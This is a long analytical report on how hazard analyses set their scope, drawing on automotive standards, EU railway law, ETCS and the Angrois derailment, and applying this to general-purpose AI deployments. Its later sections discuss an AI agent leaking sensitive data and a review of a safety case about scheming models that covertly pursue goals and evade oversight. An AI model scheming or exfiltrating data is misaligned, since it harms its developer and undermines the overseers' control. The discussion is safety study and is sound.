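Defenders of the standards can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. They would argue that the exclusions are documented and that each is covered elsewhere. A table in ISO 21448 matches causes of hazards to standards. For example, it assigns cyberattacks to ISO/SAE 21434 and eye damage from a laser sensor to a laser safety standard.

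Comparing the lane-centring and highway chauffeur studies somewhat supports the first premise. Largely the same people analysed a similar steering function in both, but the definitions and lists of hazards differed.

| Lane centring, 2018 | Highway chauffeur, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Too much steering and too little steering | Combined into one hazard, leaving the lane or road |
| Unexpected switch-off | Left out, because it comes from an electronic fault |
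| Bad handover of control | Treated as a cause of other hazards |
| Interference with other vehicle systems | Kept, for more important safety systems |
| (The system did not change lanes) | Changing into an occupied space; unfinished lane change |

The experiment was not controlled, because the team changed the standard, the level of automation and the functions at once. Adding lane changes predictably produced lane-change hazards. It is more interesting that unexpected switch-off dropped off the list, because a driver would face the same danger under either standard. By comparison, switching from HAZOP to STPA had left the final list for lane centring unchanged.

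A better test would give several teams the same car with different item definitions. Other teams would all use the same definition, to show how much analysts disagree even when the definition doesn't change. The same design would work for comparing language models.

A reader can check the fourth premise more easily, by asking who examines each thing that Becker and colleagues left out of the lane-centring study.

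| Left out of the lane-centring study | Where somebody examines it |
|---|---|
| Misread lane markings | The 2020 study, for a different system |
| Faults in the steering or brakes | Companion reports that assume an attentive driver |
| Faults in the active differential, which can turn the car by driving some wheels harder than others | No report in the project |
| Wrong requests from a traffic-jam assistant | A separate analysis that the study calls for but does not assign |
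| A supervisory computer that takes over the driver's role | A separate analysis that the study calls for but does not assign |
| Improper maintenance | No analysis named |
| Fire | No analysis named |

The defence works best for the steering and brakes, although the companion reports would need changes before a carmaker could rely on them for a Level 3 car. It is weaker for the active differential, which Becker and colleagues describe as a possible way to carry out lane centring's requests, or as a backup if the steering fails. They exclude it along with the steering and brakes, but mention in a footnote that the project includes no separate analysis of it, so nobody has taken responsibility for the hazard.

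This was a research project on an imaginary car. A carmaker selling a real one would need to analyse its differential, and other parts of ISO 26262 deal with servicing. Fire also has its own rules, but ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both exclude most fires, so neither standard covers all the hazards that an item definition leaves out.

Naming another standard does not guarantee a good analysis. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a case study of software that plans a car's path, reports that there is little experience with ISO 21448 and that few case studies have been published. Patel and colleagues narrowed 1,014 search results to 51 papers from 2018 to 2023 for their review. Companies may know more than they publish, but a team that leaves the analysis of misread lane markings to colleagues working under ISO 21448 should probably ask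 to see the results.

The carmaker could fill every row of the table and still miss a combination, such as the faulty steering motor and the driver with a book. Different analyses cover the two, and each looks acceptable until someone reads the assumptions in the other analysis.

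## Hazards passed to another party at a railway boundary

The lane-centring team left faults in the active differential out of its analysis without needing anyone's consent. A definition can exclude a hazard in one sentence, or simply by not mentioning it. A railway company can also decide that a hazard lies outside its system, but under Regulation 402/2013 it may then have to find another party that knows about the hazard, judges the risk and agrees to control it.

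At the automated level crossing, snow on the radar's housing might hide a person from the radar. The manufacturer cannot clear snow from a crossing hundreds of kilometres away. It could just write that snow is outside the scope of its analysis, or it could tell the crossing's owner that somebody has to keep the housing clear. The snow is outside the radar's boundary either way, but only telling the owner gives anyone a reason to clear it.

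### How a hazard changes hands

The proposer (the organisation making the change) first lists the companies involved and what each will do. The companies on both sides of each interface must then look for hazards together, with the proposer coordinating. At the crossing, this would bring the radar's manufacturer and the barrier designers into one discussion, where the manufacturer might learn that the barriers are metal.

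When a company needs a safety measure that it cannot carry out itself, it must get another company's agreement and then transfer the hazard to that company. The proposer may only assign requirements that fall within each company's "responsibility and domain of control". If the companies cannot agree, the proposer must find a solution.

Under the European Commission's rules, a transferred hazard counts as controlled only when the receiving company has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution, so a manufacturer cannot treat a hazard as controlled just because it has sent its customer a warning.

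The companies keep track of all this in the hazard record. An entry for the snow might look like this:

| What the record must include | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The radar reports an empty crossing when someone is on it |
| Origin | Snow on the housing, from the manufacturer's analysis |
| Safety measures | A heater in the housing; inspections on very cold nights |
| Assumptions | The heater's power supply does not fail for more than an hour |
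| How the proposer judged the risk acceptable | Explicit risk estimation |
| Who controls it | The crossing's builder for the heater; the infrastructure manager for inspections |

The proposer keeps the hazard record until the change is accepted, and then the company that operates the system maintains it. Even a hazard too small to analyse further goes into the record, with a reason that an assessor can check.

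The regulation also covers measures that turn out not to work. If a technician finds that the heater cannot cope with wet snow, the technician's company has to tell the proposer, who tells the builder. The builder must then warn everyone affected, including those at any other crossings it knows use the same heater.

### From a generic product to a particular line

An application condition is something the user of a product must do or ensure for the product's safety argument to hold. Even when equipment meets the regulation's numerical failure targets, its risk is acceptable only if the proposer has identified these conditions, recorded them and transferred them to whoever must show that the equipment fits safely into the railway. The conditions resemble the assumptions attached to a chip developed out of context, but European law requires the proposer to transfer them.

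Jovicic (2020), in *Clarification Note on Safe Integration*, a non-binding guide from the EU's railway agency, describes how requirements pass down from the railway to its suppliers and conditions come back up. The recipient of a condition can comply with it or find another measure that makes the risk acceptable, so the condition may change on the way:

1. The manufacturer designs the radar for any crossing. Its condition is that the user must keep snow off the housing.
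2. The crossing's builder fits a heater that works down to −15°C. It passes on a narrower condition, that somebody must inspect the housing on colder nights.
3. The infrastructure manager knows that this line runs through a valley where the temperature sometimes falls to −25°C. It can send a technician on those nights, or give the crossing back to the signaller.
4. If neither is practical, trains will have to approach slowly, and the companies that run them will have to instruct their drivers.

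The manufacturer does not know about the valley, so the hazard stays under control only if the infrastructure manager receives the condition in a form it can use.

Jovicic acknowledges that a train manufacturer may apply for authorisation before it has a customer, so nobody can confirm that they have received the hazards and will control them. In that case, the manufacturer can only state the conditions clearly and pass them to the eventual users.

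By then it may also be too late to change the design. Jovicic gives the example of a financial consortium or regional authority that buys a fleet of trains without consulting the company that will run them. He wants such buyers to involve the operator from the tender stage, when the supplier can still remove a hazard, instead of leaving the operator with restrictive conditions. Even when every legal step is followed, a hazard can be passed to a company that can do little about it except write instructions for its staff.

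### Integration into the whole railway

Point 1.2.7 of the regulation's first annex makes the proposer responsible for ensuring that risk management covers both the system and its integration into the railway as a whole. This responsibility applies "independently from the definition of the system under assessment".

On a European railway, a named organisation must make sure that another analysis covers what the first one left out. This answers the fourth premise of the argument against narrow definitions, which was that nothing guarantees such coverage.

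Jovicic takes "safe integration" to mean that a new part must have no unacceptable effect on the safety of the railway around it, including the people who operate and maintain it and the unchanged equipment. He adds that this applies whether or not the change is significant. According to him, railway companies often take the term to mean only that the parts are technically compatible.

Jovicic also warns against dividing a railway into subsystems, waiting for suppliers to develop them, and then showing compliance with each supplier's conditions. Jovicic concludes that good analyses of the parts cannot always make up for a missing analysis of the whole. Suppose the traffic lights at the nearby road junction turn red just as the barriers start to close, and the resulting queue traps a car on the tracks. The radar, barriers and traffic lights may all be working as their makers intended, and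 the queue may not appear in any maker's list of conditions. Somebody has to study the crossing and the road together to find this hazard.

Point 1.2.7 therefore assigns responsibility for a gap but gives no method for finding one. The proposer must identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards of the system, its functions and its interfaces, which again requires the system definition. Jovicic calls an exhaustive system definition the most critical input to the work. The rule probably helps most with hazards that somebody suspected but regarded as another company's job. It helps much less with hazards nobody has thought of, because nobody can transfer or record them.

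### The core hazard of the European Train Control System

The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers how fast and how far they may go, and commands the brakes if they exceed those limits. Equipment beside the track sends the limits to the train by radio or through balises, which are transponders fixed between the rails. UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers, analyses ETCS hazards to derive the minimum safety requirements for equipment inside a stated boundary, while leaving manufacturers as much freedom as possible in how they build it (UNISIG, 2022).

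The requirements are in UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), or SUBSET-091, which defines the core hazard as:

> Exceedance of the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS.

The words "as advised to ETCS" exclude errors in the data given to ETCS from the core hazard. If an engineer preparing the data for a line enters a limit of 180 km/h for a curve that is safe only up to 80 km/h, ETCS will let a train take the curve at 180 km/h. The train may derail, but the core hazard has not occurred, because the train never exceeded the limit ETCS was given.

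| Error | Within the core hazard? |
|---|---|
| The on-board equipment underestimates the train's speed | Yes |
| It fails to command the brakes when it should | Yes |
| It commands the brakes, but they do not work | No, the brakes are outside ETCS |
| The driver enters the right train data, and the equipment stores something else | Yes |
| Someone supplies the wrong train length | No, preparing data is outside ETCS |
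| Engineers prepare the wrong speed limit for a curve | No, for the same reason |
| The interlocking wrongly reports that the track is clear | No, the interlocking is outside ETCS |
| The driver goes too fast where ETCS has no speed limit to enforce | No |

The maximum rate for the core hazard is one occurrence per billion hours for the onboard equipment, and the same for the trackside equipment that the train meets. These limits exclude the errors marked "No" in the table, so they don't represent the chance that a train will go too fast.

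UNISIG defines an auxiliary hazard for situations in which ETCS has no information on safe speed and distance. It occurs if ETCS endangers the train by interacting wrongly with the driver, for instance by displaying the wrong train speed. Neither hazard covers a driver who speeds while the display is correct.

The analysis still includes driver errors that ETCS is meant to protect against, and the analysts estimate how often drivers make them. They assume that a trained driver fails at a simple, familiar task once in 1,000 attempts. For a complicated or pressing situation that no training or procedure covers, they assume a failure rate of 20% to 90%.

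UNISIG assigns some of the excluded errors to other parties and leaves others out of scope. It lists data preparation as something ETCS depends on, and requires its quality to be appropriate to the required safety level. It sets no numerical target, so the people responsible have to work out how critical each piece of data is to the whole railway. Assumptions about how well a country's existing signalling performs are out of scope. Any railway that installs ETCS must do its own risk assessment, which point 1.2.7 requires to cover the existing signalling too.

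The targets also come with conditions. One is that trains spend less than 20% of their time in modes where ETCS does not supervise speed and distance. On a line where that share is 40%, the railway might miss the targets even if all the equipment met its requirements, so somebody would have to analyse the difference.

The boundary seems reasonable to me as a boundary for manufacturers, who cannot control what a railway's engineers type into a database.

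 It does leave a good deal for each railway to check, including the places where ETCS stops.

### The derailment at Santiago de Compostela

On 24 July 2013, a passenger train entered a curve at Angrois, just outside Santiago de Compostela in north-western Spain, at about 200 km/h. The limit was 80 km/h. The train derailed, killing 80 people and injuring more than 140.

Bustos (2026) explains in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* that the high-speed line had ETCS, but the equipment on this type of train had been off since June 2012 because faults kept causing unwanted stops. Renfe, which ran the train, went back to ASFA, an older Spanish system that did not brake automatically for excess speed. Adif, the infrastructure manager, approved the switch for a month at first, but it was still in place 13 months later. The curve also had no transponders to check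 a train's speed, according to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment*.

The driver therefore had to remember to slow down. He said his cue to brake was a signal about 3.6 km before the curve, roughly 65 seconds away at that speed. He was on the phone to the train's ticket inspector, who had called about passengers getting off at a later station. Under UNISIG's current definition, the overspeed would not count as the core hazard, because nobody had advised ETCS of the speed limit at the curve.

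In July 2024, a trial court convicted both the driver and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former head of traffic safety. Crónica Económica quotes the judge's finding that both had unlawfully increased a risk they were obliged to prevent. The judge found that the driver had lost track of where he was after taking a non-urgent call. Railvolution reports that contractors had identified the curve as a possible derailment risk and that Adif carried out no risk assessment.

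On 23 January 2026, the provincial court of A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte by two votes to one and upheld the driver's sentence of two and a half years. According to Bustos, the majority reasoned that no Spanish or European rule in 2011 required an extra risk study, and that the risk was acceptable for the driver to bear under the norms of the time. They also found that it was not nearly certain that a study would have led to automatic protection at the curve, and declined to assess the 2011 decisions with hindsight.

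The dissenting judge held that the CENELEC standards did require a risk evaluation before the line opened, and that skipping it had put the whole burden on the driver. Praza Pública's *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois* (2026) points out that the majority's view implies that the rules themselves allowed a driver's lapse to cause an accident like this. The acquittal settles Cortabitarte's criminal liability but does not show that relying on the driver was a good safety measure.

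Other claims remain opinions or allegations. Expert witnesses said working ETCS would have stopped the train in time, and two of them said disconnecting it had multiplied the risk by a million. Bustos also reports that engineers at Ineco, a public engineering company, had advised against running these trains without ETCS. Spain's rail accident commission, CIAF, completed its *Informe final sobre el accidente grave ferroviario nº 0054/2013* (2014), but victims still want an independent technical investigation, according to Praza Pública's *Adamuz é froito dun Estado que tras Angrois mirou a outro lado* (2026).

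Bustos describes the January ruling as final, with no ordinary appeal, but Europa Press' *Trece años de Angrois* (2026) reported appeals to the Constitutional Court in July and a request to pardon the driver. In September, a court in Santiago began to enforce the sentence and gave the insurer QBE a month to pay the outstanding compensation, according to El Salto's *El Tribunal de Instancia de Santiago comienza la ejecución de la sentencia* (2026). RTVE's *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia* (2026) reported that a judge supported a partial pardon days later.

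Regulation 402/2013 has applied only since May 2015, so it can't be used to judge what Adif and Renfe had to do in 2011 and 2012. If a similar line opened today and the full process applied, the infrastructure manager would have to enter overspeed at the curve in the hazard record and name the party that controlled it. If that party was the train operator, the operator would have to evaluate the risk and agree. Switching off the trains' ETCS later would be a change to the vehicles, with the operator as proposer. Jovicic warns against neglecting temporary risks, which can last for years.

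The two companies could still agree on a weak measure. They might also argue that standard procedure was a code of practice that already controlled the hazard, much as the majority accepted that Adif had followed the normal procedure. But if they estimated the risk explicitly, they would have to put a number on the driver's memory. With UNISIG's figure of one failure in 1,000 and an imaginary ten trains a day, a driver would forget to brake on cue this often:

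10 × 365 ÷ 1,000 = 3.65 times a year

Most drivers would presumably notice in time to brake hard, and UNISIG did not choose its figure for this curve. But even if only one lapse in 100 went uncorrected, a train would enter the curve too fast about once every 27 years.

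## Whether a general-purpose AI model can have an item definition

UNISIG could define the core hazard of ETCS in one line because its members agreed on what ETCS was for. A developer trying to do the same for a general-purpose AI model would get stuck much earlier, when listing the model's functions, because people might use it to translate a recipe, check a tax return and repair a database.

It is tempting to conclude that such a model cannot have an item definition at all. The argument starts from the way Becker and colleagues found hazards in lane centring, by listing 24 functions and asking how each could go wrong:

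- To find malfunctions, analysts need a list of intended functions.
- A general-purpose model has no closed list of functions.
- Other people choose its interfaces and environment after its release.
- Therefore nobody can analyse the model as an item.

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the first two points about household robots that take instructions in ordinary language. It describes conventional hazard analysis as "enumerating risks for static, finite functional definitions" and argues that open-ended instructions create "an effectively infinite functional space".

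This is a good argument against treating a model on its own as an item like power steering. It is weaker against describing a particular use of a model, and some kinds of hazard analysis don't start from functions anyway.

### Starting from losses

STPA, the second method in the lane-centring study, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) helping researchers inside an AI company. He never listed the research tasks it might do. But he did have to write down a good deal else before he could look for unsafe actions:

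- The agent can read and change files in a code repository, and it can use web pages through a browser.
- The system is the whole company, and the internet is outside the boundary.
- Fourteen entities matter, including the user, the file store, the people who audit suspicious work and the internet.
- Six losses are unacceptable, starting with the unauthorised loss of intellectual property.

Mylius took 18 hazards as already identified and traced one of them, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. So hazard analysis can work without a list of functions, but it then needs an inventory of who or what controls each part of the system.

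The results depend heavily on that inventory. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a program in which a language model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates four slots for each control action, one for each way it could be unsafe, such as happening at the wrong time. An agent with ten control actions gets 40 slots, and the language model has to fill each one or explain why it does not apply. If the agent can also send email but the control structure omits this, the program creates no slots for it, and the analysis looks just as complete.

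A list of losses can have gaps too. All six of Mylius's losses are losses to the AI company, although he says that a full analysis might include losses to other people. His agent can use web pages, so it could conceivably damage a stranger's website. That damage would count as a loss on his list only if the company lost money, reputation or a court case as a result.

An analysis that starts from hazards also needs a description of the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement that safeguards always match or exceed "the actual capabilities and autonomy level of the deployed AI model". To check this, somebody has to know what the safeguards are and what the model may do without approval. The same model has very little autonomy in a chat window and much more when it can run commands on a server.

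Chen and colleagues have another way round the missing list. Their method starts from the people and objects in an instruction, such as "Deliver hot soup while a child is playing":

1. Software picks out the important terms, here the child and the delivery.
2. It looks up their attributes in a set of rules written by experts. Children move suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery has to stay stable.
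3. A language model works out what could happen when the attributes combine. In this case, the robot stops sharply to avoid the child, and the soup slops out and scalds the child.

The team turned 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios by combining up to three factors at a time. Human reviewers and a separate language model both rated the results above those the same model produced without the attributes. The method would be useful for a robot whose owner might ask for anything, but it relies on the experts' rules. A later step, which writes the safety requirements, also uses a list of the robot's capabilities, including how hard it can brake. For a model that works with text, the nearest equivalent would be a list of its tools and permissions, so the analysts would again be describing a deployment.

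### The purposes of a deployment

Suppose a law office uses a model only to summarise the changes between two versions of a contract. The guidewords from the lane-centring study work quite well on that function. "Less than intended" covers a summary that leaves out a new payment date, and "incorrect direction" covers one that reports that a liability limit has risen when it has fallen. "Not requested" covers the model editing the contract as well as summarising it.

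A model with no closed list of functions can therefore have a fairly short closed list in a particular deployment. Early definitions of safety cases for frontier AI also refer to a particular deployment. Feakins and colleagues quote two of them. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as giving reasons to expect no serious harm from a system "deployed to a particular setting". Buhl and colleagues require the system to be "safe enough to deploy in a given way".

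But the law office's list does not stop the model from doing other things. A steering motor can only turn, whereas a lawyer can type a question about chest pain into the contract tool, and the model may well answer it. The definition therefore has to cover requests outside the tool's purpose, much as the definition of a highway chauffeur has to cover the car leaving the motorway.

Analysts also learn less from a list of functions when the item is a model than when it is a machine. Engineers build power steering to perform the functions they have listed. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that the design of a machine-learning model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Even a complete list of what the office wants from its model would leave out other things the model can do.

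Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with a system doing what its makers intended, because the intent itself can cause harm. If a debt collector asks a model for a letter that will frighten people into paying, and the letter works, nothing has malfunctioned, so the harm would fall outside ISO 26262's definition of a hazard. The European railway regulation requires only a possible accident, but the letter would count only under a very broad reading of "accident".

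### Conditions of use that a customer can check

Chip makers, like model developers, don't choose the interfaces and environments in which their products will be used, so they develop the chip out of context, for assumed conditions that the customer later checks. A model's developer could also write assumptions of use, but some would be much easier for a customer to check than others.

| Assumption of use | Could a customer check it? |
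|---|---|
| The model cannot make payments | Yes, from its permissions |
| All users are employees | Yes, from the list of accounts |
| A person approves each command before it runs | Partly: the records show that someone clicked "approve", but they might not have read the command |
| The customer's instructions do not weaken the model's safeguards | Only by testing, and a small change in wording might call for another test |
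| Requests resemble the ones the developer tested | Hardly, because there is no obvious way to measure the resemblance |

Christensen and colleagues could measure resemblance for an aircraft system because they could describe each situation as a set of numbers. It is much harder to choose numbers that distinguish a harmless question about medicine from a dangerous one.

The chip maker also promises something in return, such as a failure rate that the customer can subtract from the total failure rate its system is allowed. Khlaaf argues that engineers cannot quantify the failures of machine-learning systems the way they quantify those of control equipment. A developer can measure how often a model fails on a fixed set of tasks, but a customer with different tasks can't simply subtract that rate from a safety target.

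Customers can also change what the model can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the capabilities of frontier systems "depend on context, prompting, tool integrations, and downstream system interactions". A developer's finding that a model cannot break into a computer may not hold once a customer connects the model to hacking software.

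Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management for frontier AI, beginning with scope. They found "limited guidance" on drawing boundaries for systems made of many modules or of parts from several companies, and no standard way to list the parts a system depends on or who is responsible for each interface. They write that this results in "blind spots at integration points". One proposal is an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's components, but it would not by itself establish who is responsible for the connections between them.

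The review sorts open problems by their cause. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the neglect of foreseeable misuse to poor implementation, which suggests that companies could do better with methods they already have. They treat boundaries as a challenge to traditional risk management itself. One reason is that roles overlap, since some companies both develop models and sell services based on them, and a customer who trains a model further is partly a developer too. European railway law partly addresses this by making the proposer responsible for the whole risk assessment, however many suppliers there are.

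*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that hazard analysis suits applications built on machine learning and can find harms beyond traditional safety risks. But it acknowledges that predefined boundaries limit which risks and solutions analysts consider.

### An operational domain for AI

Khlaaf proposes giving AI systems an operational design domain, as developers already do for automated vehicles. She argues that without one, the "sheer number of applications" has made the risks of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate.

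She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle that might fly, float or drive. In her view, it would go against established safety practice to assume that somebody must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task. A developer who wants people to use a model in many fields should instead assess the risks of each intended use.

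Khlaaf divides the domain into five categories, which the table applies to the law office.

| Category | Some of Khlaaf's subcategories | Possible entry for the law office |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Law, human health, journalism | Law |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system uses, people who check its work | Lawyers; clients named in the contracts |
| Vector (the route by which harm can arise) | Training data, source code, user interface | Uploaded contracts |
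| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language | Contracts in a client's second language |
| Assets | Data, tools, money | Confidential documents; clients' money |

Assessors go through every subcategory and consider the hazards that could arise from their interaction. Khlaaf lists 17 applications, eight main kinds of user or agent, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset. Even without the vectors, that gives

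17 × 8 × 19 × 7 = 18,088 combinations.

Choosing one application reduces this to 1,064. Many of those would be irrelevant, and a team could group others, so the work starts to look feasible.

The categories are more useful for helping assessors decide where to look than for limiting what the system does. A car can use its map and speedometer to check whether it is within a limit such as "divided motorways, up to 80 mph". "Law" covers both a parking fine and a murder trial, and a chat system has no equivalent instruments for checking whether a request falls within that category. A developer could use a second model to detect requests outside the domain, but that model would also make mistakes.

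A definition would also have to state what happens when the system leaves its domain. For the contract tool, declining to answer is usually safe. But stopping at once might be the worst option for an agent that has moved half the records from one database to another, just as an automated driving system cannot safely switch off at speed.

Khlaaf's three worked examples don't test these difficulties. Two concern narrow systems (a skin cancer classifier and the planning software of an automated vehicle), and the third concerns distress among people who label toxic material for training. Even so, her strongest point, that an assessment needs a stated use, does not depend on the details of the five categories.

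### Defining a model by what it can do

Other people define a model by its capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) "defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without fixed thresholds" for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. In developers' safety frameworks, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add particular safeguards.

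This approach is attractive because one finding can cover every customer. If a model cannot give anyone useful help with a chemical weapon, it cannot do so in a law office, a school or a laboratory, so nobody has to list the deployments.

Such a finding still depends partly on how the model is deployed. The World Internet Conference says the boundary of frontier AI moves with "tools, permissions and operating environments". To show that a model lacks an ability in every deployment, testers therefore have to give it tools at least as good as any customer could. Once a model has the dangerous ability, its safety depends on safeguards that differ between deployments, such as filters, monitoring and limits on who may use it.

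Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. The thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible, and often leave out external factors, such as who might want to cause it. Under a US aviation criterion, by contrast, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight hours. This criterion specifies an outcome, a rate and an activity. A threshold that specifies only a capability helps engineers less in deciding how strong a safeguard should be. Ziosi and colleagues add that thresholds work poorly for some risks, including risks to fundamental rights, because tests of a model's performance don't reveal them.

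Developers can also start from a short list of catastrophic outcomes, as Clymer and colleagues do when they consider harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals counts as a hazardous event only when the damage reaches that level. In ISO 26262, analysts identify the hazard first and rate its severity afterwards, so a steering fault that could cause only light injuries is still included. Starting with catastrophes saves a lot of work, but developers should not present the result as a full hazard analysis.

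Feakins and colleagues see a more fundamental problem with current safety cases for frontier AI. Developers justify using safety cases by pointing to their success in industries such as nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless developers also adopt the methods behind that success. They object particularly to cases that rest on tests of a finished model, because aircraft are safe as a result of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

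This criticism is persuasive about timing, since a developer who describes the intended use only at release can no longer design for it. But Feakins and colleagues find scope difficult too. The top-level goal in their example, "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", specifies neither an application nor an operating environment. They offer it only as a basic illustration, but a full safety case would have to specify both.

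### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of definition. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The requirements for a system depend largely on its "intended purpose", which the law defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". This includes the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in instructions, sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. If the purpose includes a use the law lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider has to meet stricter requirements.

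The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would largely prevent providers of general-purpose systems from avoiding those requirements by not mentioning high-risk uses. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

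Under this reading, a general-purpose system may count as a tool for screening job applicants when its provider's description doesn't mention them. Leaving a function out of a car's item definition, by contrast, tends to keep that function out of the analysis.

A provider cannot exclude a use through its terms of service if its advertising promotes that use. For instance, a ban on recruitment in the terms would not be enough if the provider also published a video of a manager using the system to rank CVs. The European Commission wants limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. A railway assessor would probably ask for more, such as evidence that the limits work.

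DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues instead that users rather than the provider define the intended purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT, because they decide what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to the provider's intention. But the Act does give users a role, since a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. This resembles the railway rule under which a company that installs a product becomes the proposer of a new change.

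The draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, is not binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that consultation closed on 23 July and that the final version should follow by the end of the year. The rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Intended purpose is a useful start on an item definition because one company has to state what the system is for. It is less useful for setting the scope of hazard analysis, since it is used here mainly to sort systems into legal categories. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game such categories and that general-purpose systems don't fit easily into any one of them.

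### A chat service, a programming interface and internal agents

The strength of the argument against an item definition depends on who controls the deployment. The table compares three common arrangements, including a model sold through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send it requests and receive replies.

| | Open chat service | Model sold through a programming interface | Agents inside the developer's company |
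|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it is for? | Users, one request at a time | The customer | The developer |
| Who chooses its tools and permissions? | The developer | Mostly the customer | The developer |
| Who knows its surroundings? | Nobody fully | The customer, mostly | The developer, except for the internet |

The developer of an open chat service can describe its boundary and most of its interfaces, because it runs the service, but the functions are harder to describe. STPA would let analysts start from losses instead of functions, and include the users, the developer's staff and the safeguards in the control structure. Khlaaf's approach would require a risk assessment for each intended application, perhaps all 17 on her list, which would be a large but finite amount of work. Under the European Commission's draft, a service that its provider advertises for almost everything would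 count as high-risk unless the provider clearly excluded the high-risk uses.

The argument is strongest for a model sold through a programming interface. A customer's software might use the model to check whether a message sounds urgent. The model's developer might see the message and the reply without knowing whether the software is sorting complaints about late parcels or requests for an ambulance. The developer alone could not write an item definition that properly covers both uses.

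The best available approach is probably to treat the model as an element developed out of context. The developer would state its assumptions of use and test the model for dangerous capabilities while it has access to the strongest tools customers might add. Each customer would define its own deployment. An ambulance service, for example, would have to check whether the developer had assumed that a slow or wrong reply could not hurt anyone. This approach fails if the customer never reads the assumptions or if they are too vague to check.

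Agents inside the developer's own company are the easiest of the three to define. The company chooses the tasks, writes the instructions, grants the permissions and employs the users, so the claim that other people choose the interfaces is mostly false here. The company can limit an agent to a fixed list of files and commands, even if its research tasks are open-ended. Intended purpose is less useful in this case, because an internal agent may have no sales materials or instructions for use that state it.

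Mylius puts the internet outside the boundary, as Becker and colleagues did with the car's steering. The steering has its own engineers, who can compare assumptions with the lane-centring team, but nobody can take responsibility for a hazard on behalf of the internet. If an agent with a browser might damage other people's computers, the company would have to control that hazard from its own side of the boundary.

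## What AI developers and regulators now write down about scope

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company, which should be the easiest kind of deployment to define. Six outside reviewers studied the safety case for three months but could not determine where the "AI model" ended or how much of Google counted as "internal".

### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

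The safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. Its top-level claim is that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if the model had such goals. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, the model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
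2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows without anyone having to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder. Google DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat models, and the second with tests.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The team came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London, and each member worked on the review about one day a week. They first read the case separately so that they would not influence each other's doubts. They then used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to check the case's scope, logic and evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases against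 important parts of the argument.

Google DeepMind had little part in the review. It clarified the intent of the top-level claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers understood that the company had deliberately made the claim broad because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the case had supported a decision to deploy the model. The company's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the company's safety framework describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only a research exercise. They praise the case as unusually explicit and regard its gaps as typical of the field.

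The case also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

### Where the model ends and how far "internal" reaches

"AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the language model with its memory, tools and guardrails and the software that runs it as an agent. Barrett and colleagues also found no account of how many copies would run, what each could do without approval, or what would happen after an update. They therefore drew their own eleven-component model of the system.

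| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| Human governance | The person who sets the tasks; the person who reviews the work and can intervene |
| Orchestration | Agent software; the assembly of prompts and context; memory |
| Inference | The language model |
| Control and execution | Access control; the gateway to tools; safety monitors; logs; incident response |

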